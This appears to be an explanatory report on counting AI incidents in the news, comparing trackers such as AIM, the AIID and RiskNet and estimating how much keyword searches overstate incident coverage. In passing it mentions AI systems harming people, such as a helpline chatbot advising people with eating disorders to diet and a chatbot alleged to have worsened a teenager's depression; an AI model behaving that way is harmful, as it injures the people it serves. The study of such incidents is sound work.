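# Measuring news coverage of AI incidents: keyword search, supervised relevance filtering, and how far keyword counts overstate public attention

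## What is being counted when AI incidents are tracked in the news

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system does harm. Examples include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a cloned voice being used to talk a pensioner out of her savings, and a helpline chatbot advising people with eating disorders to diet. Nobody keeps a complete register of these events. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI has no equivalent of the specialist teams that investigate aviation accidents and publish their findings. The public record consists mostly of what journalists happen to write, so researchers and public bodies count news reports.

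AI incident trackers produce very different counts. The AI Incident Database (AIID), whose editors check submissions by hand, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automatic system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reached 435 in January 2026 alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes both sets of figures. AIM's count for that month exceeds AIID's for all of 2025, partly because AIM scans far more news and partly because the two don't quite count the same thing.

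### From a mention of AI to an incident

A chart of "AI incidents in the news" may show any of these:

- **Articles that mention AI.** The term occurs somewhere, perhaps only in a football report that credits an "AI-powered" camera.
- **Articles about AI.** AI is the subject: a product, a company's results, a new law.
- **Risk discussions.** The article deals with dangers of AI but reports no specific incident.
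- **Incident reports.** The article describes a specific incident, with an identifiable actor, a system, and a time or place.
- **Incidents.** These are the events themselves, and several reports may cover one event.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of AI risk news in English and Chinese, started from 674 million articles in one large archive. A keyword search kept 2.30 million as AI-related. A language model then classified 390,000 of those as concerning AI risk, and only 80,200 as reporting a specific event. The keyword count is therefore nearly 29 times the number of event reports. The classifiers make errors, but no plausible error rate would explain a gap that large. Across all its sources, *RiskNet* groups about 265,000 event reports into 54,386 incidents, an average of just under five reports each.

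Most AI coverage has little to do with harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) reports that 19.1% of 91,930 AI articles mention any negative impact. In a hand-labelled sample from Zhang and colleagues, 30% concerned risk, and two thirds of that was discussion.

The levels don't nest perfectly. Risk discussions and incident reports are two kinds of writing about AI risk, and neither is a subset of the other. An article can also report an AI incident without using the term "AI", which puts it outside the first group.

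The right level depends on the purpose of the count. The OECD built AIM to give governments evidence for policy and regulation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists further uses of incident information, including preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies. The incident is the natural unit for all of these uses, so five articles about one crash should count as one incident.

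Risk assessors want a broader range of articles, including discussions of risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) argues that assessments tend to focus on the technology itself, and that news can show how it interacts with the people and institutions around it. The paper also draws on research into agenda-setting, the idea that heavy coverage of an issue leads the public to regard it as important. A claim about public concern therefore requires counting all articles, including repeats, though whether article counts measure attention is a separate question. A count gathered for one of these purposes can mislead when quoted for another.

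### The OECD definitions

The OECD's definitions date from May 2024, when Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set them out after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, as they define it, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

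- (a) injury or harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that safeguard basic rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident but has not done so. Its definition lists the same harms as the definition of an incident.

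The clarifications attached to these definitions determine much of what they cover. Deliberate misuse counts as use. Psychological harm falls under health, financial loss under property, and disinformation under rights. Harm can occur before a model is released, since training it on proprietary material may infringe copyright. Near misses count as hazards, as do "AI-related risks" to the extent that they could lead to incidents. Including these risks extends a definition of events to things that are hardly events.

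AIM uses these definitions to sort news. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses them as the basis for a 29-criterion reporting form meant for governments and national authorities. The European Commission sought alignment with AIM and with that form in its draft guidance on reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. Perset and Aranda had earlier drawn on the draft Act's definition of a serious incident.

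Not everyone has adopted the OECD's terms. The AIID's editors follow Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. If a bank clerk stops a victim from wiring money to a scammer with a cloned voice, the AIID would count an incident and the OECD a hazard. For RiskNet, Zhang and colleagues record whether the harm was realised or only potential, but they don't require realised harm to keep an article as an event report. Some of their events are therefore likely to be hazards in the OECD's sense.

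### Five test cases

An article about a company's launch of a new model may mention that the model passed safety tests. That article is about AI but not about an incident, and Zhang and colleagues had their annotators mark such pieces as irrelevant. The article is harder to classify if it also repeats the company's warning that the model could help people write malware. One coder would call it a risk discussion. Another, reading the OECD's clause about AI-related risks literally, might call it a hazard. A third would say the warning is boilerplate and changes nothing, which is probably the most sensible reading if it is only one sentence.

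An opinion piece on deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) is a risk discussion. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) rejected a very similar article, about the new risks deepfakes bring to internet relationships, as an incident because it gave no specific example. The AI Incident Database (AIID) classes such material separately as an "issue", meaning a harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.

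But columnists often open with a victim. If the first paragraph describes a particular woman in a particular town whose face somebody put into a fake video, the column has an actor, a type of incident, a system and a place, which is all Zhang and colleagues require of an event report. A coder who asks what the article is mainly about will label it "discussion", while one who asks whether it contains an incident will label it "incident report". Both coders are being careful, so only a written rule can settle which label to use.

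Suppose a Tesla hits a truck while on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, and the local paper covers the crash without using the term "AI". If Autopilot contributed, the crash is an incident under the OECD's definition, with injury as the harm. Autopilot fits what the OECD calls an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence a physical environment. Richards and colleagues count Tesla crashes among the typical entries in the AIID. A keyword search could still easily miss the article. The 40-term list in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) has "Self-Driving Car" and "Driverless Car" but not "Autopilot".

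Coders could disagree about this crash in two ways. Some would deny that driver assistance is AI, and the AI Incident Database warns its annotators that judging whether an AI system was involved is sometimes difficult. Others would accept that the system is AI but doubt that it contributed to the harm. Atherton and McGregor's test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An early report may not establish whether the feature was switched on.

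Suppose parents sue the maker of a chatbot, alleging that months of conversation with it made their son's depression much worse. The OECD would count this as an incident if the allegation is true, because psychological harm is harm to health, but no court has found that it is true. The AIID can still record the case, with "allegedly" in the title, provided the source describes something like psychological injury or harmful reliance and not just an offensive reply. A coder who requires proof of causation first would call it a hazard or leave it out.

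News coverage can also appear long after the incident it describes. Atherton and McGregor treat a lawsuit as a later stage of the original event, and use its filing date as the incident date only if nobody can establish when the harm took place. A monthly count of articles will put the case in the month of the filing, which may come years after the harm. In a copyright suit, the harm may lie in how the company trained the chatbot, before anyone had used it.

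Reasonable coders would disagree most about the scam. A man sent money to a caller who sounded like his granddaughter, but the police only suspect that AI cloned the voice. The OECD definitions set no standard of proof. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source says the material was AI-generated and does not merely suspect it, so a strict editor would exclude the case. But their guide also asks editors to attribute disputed findings to whoever made them, so a generous editor could include it with a "reportedly". Better definitions would settle the deepfake column, but they would help little with the scam or the crash, because the article may not contain the deciding fact.

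### News archives and incident collections

Studies draw their articles from a handful of archives. One is Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform that supplies the OECD's AI incident monitor, AIM. It groups articles about the same happening into "events" and tags them with concepts such as "facial recognition". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day. An OECD post announcing the monitor's beta version instead gave figures of 150,000 sources and over a million articles a day, so the actual volume is uncertain.

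GDELT is a free project that monitors broadcast, print and web news in over 100 languages, with event records going back to 1979, according to *A Novel Method for News Article Event-Based Embedding* (2024). Researchers can search it by keyword, but it returns links to matching articles, not their text. Allaham and colleagues retrieved 921,057 links, kept the 178,172 from recognised news outlets, and downloaded 31,252 articles. The rest were behind paywalls or on dead pages.

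The list of recognised outlets came from Media Cloud, an open platform for research on online news. Its English-language list has 1,064 web domains in 177 countries. Zhang and colleagues took their 674 million articles from Common Crawl News, the news branch of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk. The archive stores the text of articles, not just links.

Incident collections involve a further step, in which a person or a program decides what belongs in them. AIM takes Event Registry's AI-tagged events, about 1,000 a day, and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives the daily yield as around 10 in one place and 30 in another. Stanford HAI's six-month average of 326 a month fits the lower figure.

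The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Anyone may submit an article through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the scope. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Entries from September 2026 on the AIID's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page range from an AI note-taker that put a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's medical record to a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

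AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became a public repository. It too reviews submissions. It has the broadest scope of the three because it accepts "controversies" as well as incidents, and covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. A public dispute over an opaque algorithm may qualify even without demonstrated harm.

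### Precision, recall and prevalence

Three measures describe how well a search or classifier picks out relevant articles. In a random sample of 2,000 articles, annotators for Zhang and colleagues found 193 incident reports, 407 risk discussions and 1,400 articles that were neither. At those rates, 1,000 AI-related articles would include about 97 incident reports, 203 risk discussions and 700 that were neither. The search in this table is hypothetical.

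| | Selected | Not selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 80 | 17 | 97 |
| Risk discussions | 90 | 113 | 203 |
| Other AI articles | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of selected articles that are relevant. If only incident reports are relevant, precision is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of relevant articles that the search selects, here 80 out of 97, or 82%. Prevalence is the share of all examined articles that are relevant, here 97 out of 1,000, or 9.7%. A count based on the search would be 200, about twice the true number of 97, even though the search misses 17 incident reports.

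The prevalence of event reports depends on the pool of articles they are measured against. The 80,200 reports that Zhang and colleagues drew from Common Crawl News make up about one in 8,400 articles in the whole archive, but one in 29 of the articles that passed the keyword step.

Precision and recall depend just as much on the level of coverage being counted. Suppose the researcher wants all coverage of AI risk, including discussions. Then 300 articles are relevant, and the search has selected 170 of them. Precision rises to 85% and recall falls to 57%, although the search and the thousand articles are the same. A search with 85% precision for "AI risk news" may have only 40% precision for incident reports.

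## How keyword search selects articles, and why it selects the wrong ones

A keyword search matches strings of characters, so it selects any article that contains a term on its list, whatever the article is about. The result depends on the list and, less obviously, on what the search engine counts as a match.

### Building and running a query

Allaham and colleagues searched for AI news with 40 terms from an earlier project, described in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024). Allaham and Diakopoulos used the seed terms "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence" to retrieve 612 New York Times articles published between January 2017 and May 2023. A program extracted the most frequent single words and two- and three-word sequences, and the researchers picked out 31 related to AI. They then did the same with 2,724 reports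 on 529 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which added nine terms.

Some of the 40 terms name the field or its methods ("machine learning", "neural network"), some name products ("ChatGPT", "Stable Diffusion") and some name uses ("facial recognition", "predictive policing"). A few, such as "automated system" and "weapons system", also describe many things that don't involve AI. Two of the terms add no articles to an exact-phrase search. Any article that contains "large language model" also contains "language model", which is on the list too, and "general artificial intelligence" is redundant in the same way.

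Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a free news monitor, for the terms on the list. According to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (2017), quotation marks request an exact phrase, OR joins alternatives, and a minus sign excludes a term. The query `("facial recognition" OR deepfake OR chatbot)` would return every article that contains any of the three terms. Allaham and colleagues instead queried each term separately and collected the links day by day. An article that contains four of the terms then comes back four times, so the researcher has to merge the duplicates before counting articles.

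GDELT also caps a list of articles at 250 per query. A search for "artificial intelligence" could easily reach the cap on a busy day unless the researcher splits the query by hour or by country, and a count that keeps hitting 250 reflects the cap rather than the amount of coverage. A separate mode avoids this problem by returning only the number of matches for each day, but then the researcher can't check the articles.

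The same list gives quite different results on Google News, where Allaham and Diakopoulos first ran it. The search returned 665,965 articles. They were able to download the text of 595,371, and only 240,850 of those, about 40%, contained any of the 40 terms. The likely reason, according to Hernandes and Corsi (2024) in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, is that Google can return pages whose wording differs from the query, whereas the Media Cloud archive looks for the literal string. Some of the other 60% may well have been about AI, but a chart of Google News results for a set of keywords shows what Google judged relevant, and Google can change how it judges relevance at any time.

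Zhang and colleagues used a third kind of matching for RiskNet, with a list of more than 100 terms for AI technologies, systems, models and products. A program first extracts the most important keywords from each article, and the article passes if one of those is on the list. Ranking the words is meant to exclude passing mentions, so a football report that credits an AI-powered camera in its last paragraph would probably fail. Zhang and colleagues describe the step as high-recall, meant to lose very few relevant articles before a language model takes over, but the ranking may lower recall. A crash report whose top keywords are "truck", "motorway" and "police" can mention self-driving software and still fail.

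### Why irrelevant articles match

Passing mentions are probably the largest source of false matches, and they occur even when a search term is unambiguous. Sobel and Riffe (2015) searched for country names to find news about those countries, and 91% of the results were irrelevant, according to Mahl and colleagues in *Noise Pollution*. Few country names are ambiguous, so most of those articles presumably mentioned the country but were about something else.

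GDELT has a partial remedy, the "repeat" operator, which requires a word to occur at least a given number of times. The GDELT Project's *DOC 2.0 API Now Supports NEAR and REPEAT Operators* explains that an article that repeats a word is more likely to be about it. But the operator accepts only single words, such as "deepfake", and not phrases such as "facial recognition" or "artificial intelligence". Only six of the 40 AI terms are single words. The operator would also discard a short local report that names the technology once, and incident reports are often short and local.

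Keyword search also selects irrelevant articles when a term has more than one meaning. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) gives the example of "sandy", which could refer to a hurricane, a congresswoman from Florida, a congressman from Michigan, a biscuit, a beach or a hair colour. Terms on the AI list are ambiguous too. Teachers use "deep learning" for learning that goes beyond memorisation, biologists study neural networks made of cells, and "intelligence software" can mean software used by a spy agency or a sales department.

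"AI" would be a worse keyword, which may be why the list includes it only in "generative AI". A search that ignores capitals would match every article about the artist Ai Weiwei. Hernandes and Corsi discarded all keywords of three letters or fewer from their Media Cloud searches because such terms can be too generic, a rule that would remove both "AI" and "GPT".

Other terms have one clear meaning, but it covers more than AI. "Virtual reality" matches reviews of gaming headsets. "Automated system" covers telephone menus and airport baggage belts, and "weapons system" covers any delivery of missiles. Such terms got in partly because Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for phrases that were frequent in articles about AI, and those phrases can be just as frequent in other articles.

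King and colleagues rank candidate words by how well they separate relevant documents from the rest. In their example, a word counts as a sign of relevance because it appears in 5 of 10 relevant documents (50%) and 15 of 50 irrelevant ones (30%), even though most of the documents containing it are irrelevant. Even by this lenient test, "weapons system" might not count as a sign of relevance.

Some keyword matches come from outside the article, because a search over raw news pages also covers menus, advertisements and links to other stories. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable version of the Common Crawl news archive, uses a program called trafilatura to remove this text. Trafilatura scored 0.91 on a benchmark of 500 documents, where 1 is perfect, so it probably leaves in some clutter or removes some article text. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used Google Search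 to collect a year of AI coverage from 18 news sites, and had to filter the results partly because the search engine did not reliably separate the main content from the rest of the page. Even in a cleaned collection of climate news, Mahl and colleagues had to set their software to ignore the phrase "indian express app".

Boilerplate can distort a trend as well as a total. If a newspaper adds "Artificial Intelligence" to its website's menu, every page archived from then on contains the term, including pages of cricket scores. Unless researchers remove the menu text before counting, the count jumps even if the newspaper's coverage of AI hasn't changed.

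Press releases are harder to classify. Companies announce AI products constantly, and distribution services such as PR Newswire publish the announcements on pages that resemble news. Allaham and colleagues filtered out these services and news aggregators by keeping only links to outlets on Media Cloud's list, which removed four fifths of GDELT's results. The filter also drops genuine newspapers that Media Cloud doesn't list, so that figure isn't the share of press releases. It also misses press releases that a listed newspaper reprints under its own name.

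After all this filtering, 77% of a random sample of 300 articles described at least one effect of AI, good or bad. Describing an effect is a much looser standard than reporting an incident.

### Relevant articles that contain none of the terms

Keyword search also misses relevant articles, and this error is harder to see because nobody reads the articles that a search leaves out. The 40-term list lacks "Autopilot", "robotaxi" and "algorithm". Allaham and colleagues cite journalists' work on COMPAS, an American system that predicts reoffending, as an example of reporting that exposed harm, and they call COMPAS an algorithm. An article that also called it an algorithm and used none of the 40 terms would not appear in their results.

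Small differences in spelling also affect which articles a search finds. The list has "A.I." with full stops, as the New York Times writes it. Some search engines ignore full stops and would also match "AI", but a strictly literal one would miss an article that uses only "AI". The list also has "autonomous vehicles" in the plural, so a literal search for that term would miss a report that says only that an autonomous vehicle hit a cyclist. Many programs reduce words to their stems to avoid this, but doing so produces more false matches.

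A keyword list also goes out of date. Allaham and Diakopoulos took their terms from texts that ended in mid-2023, and Allaham and colleagues then applied them to news up to October 2024. The search could find an article about a product that became famous in between only if the article also used an older term. King and colleagues call the general problem conversational drift. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Twitter users followed the discussion through #BostonBombings, but users in Boston then moved to #BostonStrong and users elsewhere to #PrayForBoston, so anyone still searching for the old tag missed most of the conversation.

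News about AI may drift in a similar way, with journalists describing a new product as "an artificial intelligence chatbot" at first and using only its name once everybody knows it. If so, a fixed keyword list would miss more articles each year and understate any rise in coverage. That would partly offset the growth in passing mentions, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Seed terms limit what a keyword list can include. The newspaper articles all came from searches for "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence", so they could reveal only words that journalists use alongside those two terms. Adding the AIID reports was a sensible correction because people had selected them for what they described. The nine extra terms suggest that incident reporting has its own vocabulary.

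To measure how much a keyword list misses, a researcher needs a sample of articles the list did not select. This is impractical in a general news archive. At the rate Zhang and colleagues reported, a reader would have to go through about 8,400 random articles to find one incident report. A collection such as the AIID partly solves the problem, because a researcher can run the list over its reports and count the ones the list fails to select. That test would underestimate how much this particular list misses, because the list came partly from the same reports. The researcher would also learn little about incidents that never reached the database, some of which may be missing because their coverage never mentioned AI.

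### Whose keywords?

Most researchers think of keywords themselves rather than extracting them from thousands of documents. King and colleagues tested how well people do this with 43 participants, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college. They asked the participants to imagine 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare", from around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, and to list keywords that would select the posts about Obamacare and exclude the rest. Participants could look at a sample of the posts but were asked not to consult anything else. King and colleagues then repeated the exercise for the Boston Marathon bombing.

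The typical participant came up with eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombing, and no two people wrote the same list. Together they produced 149 different words for Obamacare, and 66% of those words each appeared on only one person's list. For the bombing, the figure was 59%.

These differences could change a researcher's conclusions about how people reacted to the bombing. King and colleagues used each of the 43 lists on the bombing to select posts, then scored them for positive and negative words. Some lists yielded posts that were very negative on average, while others yielded fairly positive ones because they had picked up expressions of solidarity after the attack.

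King and colleagues conclude that even experts are bad at thinking of keywords, which goes a little beyond what an experiment on students can show. Twitter posts also contain few words to match, so an incomplete keyword list should be less likely to miss a long news article. Their explanation does seem to apply widely. People are poor at recalling words on demand, and seeing several related words can make the remaining ones harder to recall, but they are much better at recognising a suitable word when shown it. Allaham and Diakopoulos had a computer produce the candidates and then chose among them, which relies on recognition and so avoids the worst of the problem. Two careful teams could still select different articles because they started from different newspapers.

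### Testing a query

A researcher can test a query by comparing what it selects with what human readers judge relevant. Stryker and colleagues (2006) brought this kind of test to the study of news in *Validation of Database Search Terms for Content Analysis*. They proposed judging a search phrase by its recall and precision, and showed how to do so with a search for reports about cancer. According to Mahl and colleagues, they also reviewed 83 content analyses and found that 39% stated their search terms and 6% discussed whether the terms were any good.

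Practice has improved only slightly since then. Mahl and colleagues reviewed 105 studies from 1990 to 2020 that combined search terms with automated analysis. About 73% stated the terms, but only 12% reported any measure of how well they worked. Just two studies gave all the details recommended in the guidelines.

Mahl and colleagues then ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison of a tested and an untested query. They used the Online Media Monitor, which collects climate coverage from around the world, and took English-language articles from 19 countries for 2016 to 2020. The monitor's own untested query was `climat* chang* OR global warm*`, where an asterisk allows any ending. They labelled 500 random articles by hand, counting an article as relevant if climate change was its main topic and as irrelevant if it only mentioned the subject in passing or as a comparison. Of the 500,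 283 (56.6%) were relevant. The phrase "climate change" is unambiguous, so the irrelevant 43.4% must be largely passing mentions.

To find a better query, they collected terms from earlier studies and from the most frequent words and phrases in the relevant articles. They then tested up to 40 combinations on the labelled sample. They had decided in advance that precision and recall both had to exceed 80%.

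| | Untested query | Tested query |
|---|---|---|
| Articles selected, 2016–2020 | 97,828 | 45,532 |
| Precision on the original sample | 56.6% | 86% |
| Precision on 200 new articles | not reported | 70% |
| Recall | could not be measured | 83% |
| Month of the global peak | January 2017 | June 2017 |
| Off-topic themes found by software | 53 of 80 | 14 of 45 |

The untested query selected more than twice as many articles, but coverage rose and fell in much the same way in both sets over the five years. A researcher interested in the broad trend would have reached the same conclusion with either. However, some of this similarity is due to overlap between the sets, which must be heavy because the monitor had gathered its articles with the untested query.

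The untested query put the highest point of world coverage in January 2017, and the tested one put it in June. A likely reason is that Donald Trump took office in January, when many political articles would have mentioned climate change among other things, and announced in June that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. A local peak in September 2017 also shrank to a moderate rise under the tested query. It would have been a mistake to explain the January peak as a surge of interest in the climate. People could easily make the same mistake with charts of AI incidents, since they tend to ask about the spikes.

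The sets also differed in content. In the larger one, everyday words such as "today" and "come" ranked too high, while "coal" and "carbon" ranked too low. Mahl and colleagues then used software to group each set into themes. Two thirds of the themes in the larger set were off topic, compared with just under a third in the smaller. They warn against simply deleting the off-topic themes afterwards, because themes that look relevant also contain irrelevant articles.

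The tested query's precision fell from 86% to 70% when the researchers labelled 200 new articles, because they had chosen the query for its performance on the first 500. Anyone who tries 40 queries on one sample and reports the best score will overstate how well that query works. With 70% precision and 83% recall, the tested query selects about 119 articles for every 100 relevant ones, compared with an estimate of 97 from the first sample. The untested query selects about 177.

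The recall figure is also partial, because it covers only relevant articles that the monitor's query had already found. It is the share of those articles that the tested query kept. An article about melting glaciers that used neither "climate change" nor "global warming" was never in the sample, so it could not count as a miss. Mahl and colleagues could not give a recall figure for the untested query for the same reason, since they would have needed an even broader search to compare it with.

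Mahl and colleagues replaced a poor keyword query with a better one, without using a classifier, and this removed more than half of the articles and much of the noise. Their results are evidence against using untested keywords, but they don't show that keyword search doesn't work or that researchers should use a classifier instead.

Keywords also have advantages over a classifier. As King and colleagues point out, anyone can see why a keyword rule selected the wrong article and can fix the mistake by adding or removing a word. Keyword rules run much faster, which matters with hundreds of millions of articles.

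There is still good reason to doubt that the climate result would carry over to AI incidents. Articles about climate change share distinctive words, which make it possible to write a precise query. "Fossil", for example, was 24 times as frequent in the tested set as in the untested set, after adjusting for their sizes. Articles about AI incidents have much less vocabulary in common. Reports of a crash, a cloned voice and a copyright suit share few words apart from the name of the technology, which also appears in articles about product launches. Words that mark harm, such as "victim", "accused" and "lawsuit", occur in all kinds of news.

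A researcher could combine the two groups and search GDELT for articles in which "chatbot" appears within 20 words of "lawsuit". That would find some coverage of parents suing a chatbot's maker, but also an article about a law firm that uses a chatbot to draft lawsuits. According to GDELT's documentation, words can be close together without being connected in meaning. Each added condition also excludes some real incidents. A combination that works tolerably may exist, but finding it would require a hand-labelled sample of the kind that a classifier needs, plus a second one to check that the combination works as well on articles that weren't used to choose it.

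## How far keyword counts overstate coverage of AI incidents

Researchers can use a hand-labelled sample to choose between queries. If they also have an estimate of recall, they can estimate the overcount ratio, which is the number of articles a search selects divided by the true number of relevant articles.

### Deriving the ratio

Suppose a search selects H articles with precision P and recall R. It has then found H × P relevant articles. Those make up only a fraction R of all the relevant articles that exist, so the true number T is larger:

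T = H × P ÷ R

Dividing H by T gives the overcount ratio:

H ÷ T = R ÷ P

For the earlier hypothetical search, with 40% precision and 82.5% recall, the ratio is 0.825 ÷ 0.4, or 2.06.

Recall can't exceed 1, so the ratio of the keyword count to the true number of relevant articles can't exceed 1 ÷ P, where P is precision. Precision is easy to estimate by reading a few hundred of the selected articles, while recall is harder because it depends on articles that the search didn't select. If a researcher knows only that precision is 25%, the count is at most four times the true number.

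A correct total is not evidence that a search works, because low recall and low precision offset each other. If both are 30%, the ratio is 1 and the total is correct, even though 70% of the selected articles are irrelevant and the search misses 70% of the relevant ones.

### What the RiskNet sample implies

Zhang and colleagues had people label a random sample of 2,000 AI news articles. Of these, 70% were irrelevant to risk, 20.35% discussed risk and 9.65% reported incidents. If these articles are typical of what a keyword search for AI returns, the search has a precision of 30% for coverage of AI risk and 9.65% for incident reports.

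For recall, Zhang and colleagues ran their keyword step on 9,561 articles from the AIID and AIAAIC. It selected 9,138 of them, or 95.6%. The overcount ratios are then:

- **Any article about AI risk:** 0.956 ÷ 0.30 = 3.2
- **Incident reports only:** 0.956 ÷ 0.0965 = 9.9

For every 10,000 articles that a search for AI terms returns, there are about 1,010 incident reports, so counting all 10,000 as coverage of AI incidents overstates that coverage about tenfold. Because the sample contains only 193 incident reports, the ratio of search results to incident reports could plausibly be anywhere from about 8.7 to 11.4 (a 95% interval). The ratio for all risk coverage is more precise, between 3.0 and 3.4.

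The recall figure is the weaker part of the calculation, although it changes little if we count only incident reports. Of the 9,561 articles, 6,124 passed RiskNet's event-level screening, its own standard for incident reports. Even if all 423 articles that the keyword step missed were among those 6,124, recall for incident reports would still be 93%.

The larger problem is that reports that never mention AI are unlikely to be in either collection, so the keyword step's measured recall of 95.6% does not count them as misses. True recall across all news must be lower, but nobody knows by how much. At 70% recall, the ratio for incident reports would be 7.3, and at 50% it would be 5.2.

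The figure might err in the other direction for risk discussions. Incident collections presumably hold few opinion pieces, so the test barely covers them, but a column about the dangers of AI is very likely to mention AI.

Low recall would not make the keyword count reliable. With 9.65% precision, the count would match the true number of incident reports only if the search missed more than 90% of them, so that the missed reports offset the false matches.

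### The ratio in RiskNet's full collection

The sample is small, but Zhang and colleagues also ran their language-model filter over everything they had collected. The number of articles left at each stage differs a great deal between sources:

| Source | Starting pool | AI-related | On AI risk | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl News (English, 2022–2025) | 674 million | 2.30 million | 390,000 | 80,200 |
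| OpenNewsArchive (Chinese, 2023) | 8.8 million | 65,600 | 7,900 | 1,400 |
| China News (Chinese, October 2023–2025) | – | 2.98 million | 369,000 | 177,000 |
| Trending topics on Chinese platforms (2021–2025) | 340,000 | 4,480 | 790 | – |
| Chinese news websites (2024) | – | – | 800 | – |
| AIID | 5,000 | – | 4,500 | 3,400 |
| AIAAIC | 4,500 | – | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| All sources | 683 million | 5.35 million | 777,100 | 264,700 |

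In Common Crawl News, 17% of the AI-related articles concern risk and 3.5% are incident reports. If we use those shares as precision and assume the same recall of 95.6%, the overcount ratios are 5.6 for risk and 27 for incidents. The ratios for the Chinese archive are higher, at 7.9 and 45, but its recall could be quite different because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure recall separately for Chinese.

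The hand-labelled sample gave 3.2 and 9.9, and it's unclear which set of figures to believe. No mixture of the news sources in the table could produce the sample's shares, because no source has more than 18% of its AI-related articles on risk, compared with 30% in the sample, or more than 6% incident reports, compared with nearly 10%. The annotators found 193 incident reports, but a random draw from the whole pool should have contained about 99, and chance can't explain a gap that large.

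Mistakes by the language model don't explain it either, if the model performs the same on the archives as on the sample. In the sample, it labelled about 163 articles as incident reports, while the annotators labelled 193, an undercount of 16%. It could perform worse on the archives, which contain 2.30 million articles of every kind and quality. The other likely explanation is that the sample came from a different pool. Zhang and colleagues describe its source only as "a large-scale corpus of AI-related news", which might be an earlier collection, or one from which somebody had already removed duplicates and junk. In that case, the sample's precision is higher than a raw keyword search would achieve.

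The AIID and AIAAIC rows suggest that part of the difference comes from the filter's strictness. Editors had already accepted those articles as coverage of an incident or controversy, but only 64% of them passed as event-level reports. Some of the rejections must be filter errors. Others follow from RiskNet's requirements for an event report, since a short follow-up article can easily omit the main actor or the AI system. If the filter rejected the same proportion of acceptable reports in Common Crawl News, the true number of reports there would be about 125,000, and the overcount ratio would fall from 27 to about 18.

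China News can't give an overcount ratio for keywords because its articles didn't come from a keyword search by Zhang and colleagues. They bought the collection from a commercial supplier as negative news about AI, but the filter classified only 12% of it as concerning AI risk. "Negative" may well include falling share prices and disappointing products. The supplier's selection was apparently no better at finding AI risk than the one used for Common Crawl News, but 48% of its risk articles reported a specific incident, compared with 21% in Common Crawl News.

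The evidence from RiskNet indicates that a broad keyword search in English overcounts incident reports by a factor of roughly 10 to 27, or less if keywords miss many more articles than the incident collections suggest. Dividing a different keyword count by a number from this range would be unreliable, because the estimates vary almost threefold even within one project that used one keyword list and one filter.

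### Incidents in the OECD's monitor

AIM, the OECD's incident monitor, provides a second estimate of how little AI news concerns incidents. Its software examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps about 1% or 3% of them, since the OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the number kept.

The running total of the OECD's *AIM* suggests that 30 a day is much closer to the true figure than 10. The total rose from about 17,629 incidents and hazards on 14 September 2026 to about 18,579 by 22 October and about 19,660 on 5 December. That is an increase of 2,031 in 82 days, or about 25 a day, and the rate was almost the same in both halves of the period. The figure is approximate because the OECD is still reclassifying records from before November 2024, which could add or remove old entries.

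The lower figure may count only incidents, not hazards. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, gives a monthly average that excludes hazards and works out to about 11 a day, which is close to the lower figure. AIM's recent entries also fit this reading. Of 50 entries on those three dates in autumn 2026, AIM labelled 26 as incidents and 24 as hazards. If half of the 25 daily entries are incidents, that makes 12 or 13 a day. However, the OECD describes its 10 as "incidents or hazards", so either the wording is imprecise or the figure is old.

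AIM keeps 25 entries from the 1,000 AI events it examines, or about one in 40. For incidents alone, the ratio would be one in 80 or 90.

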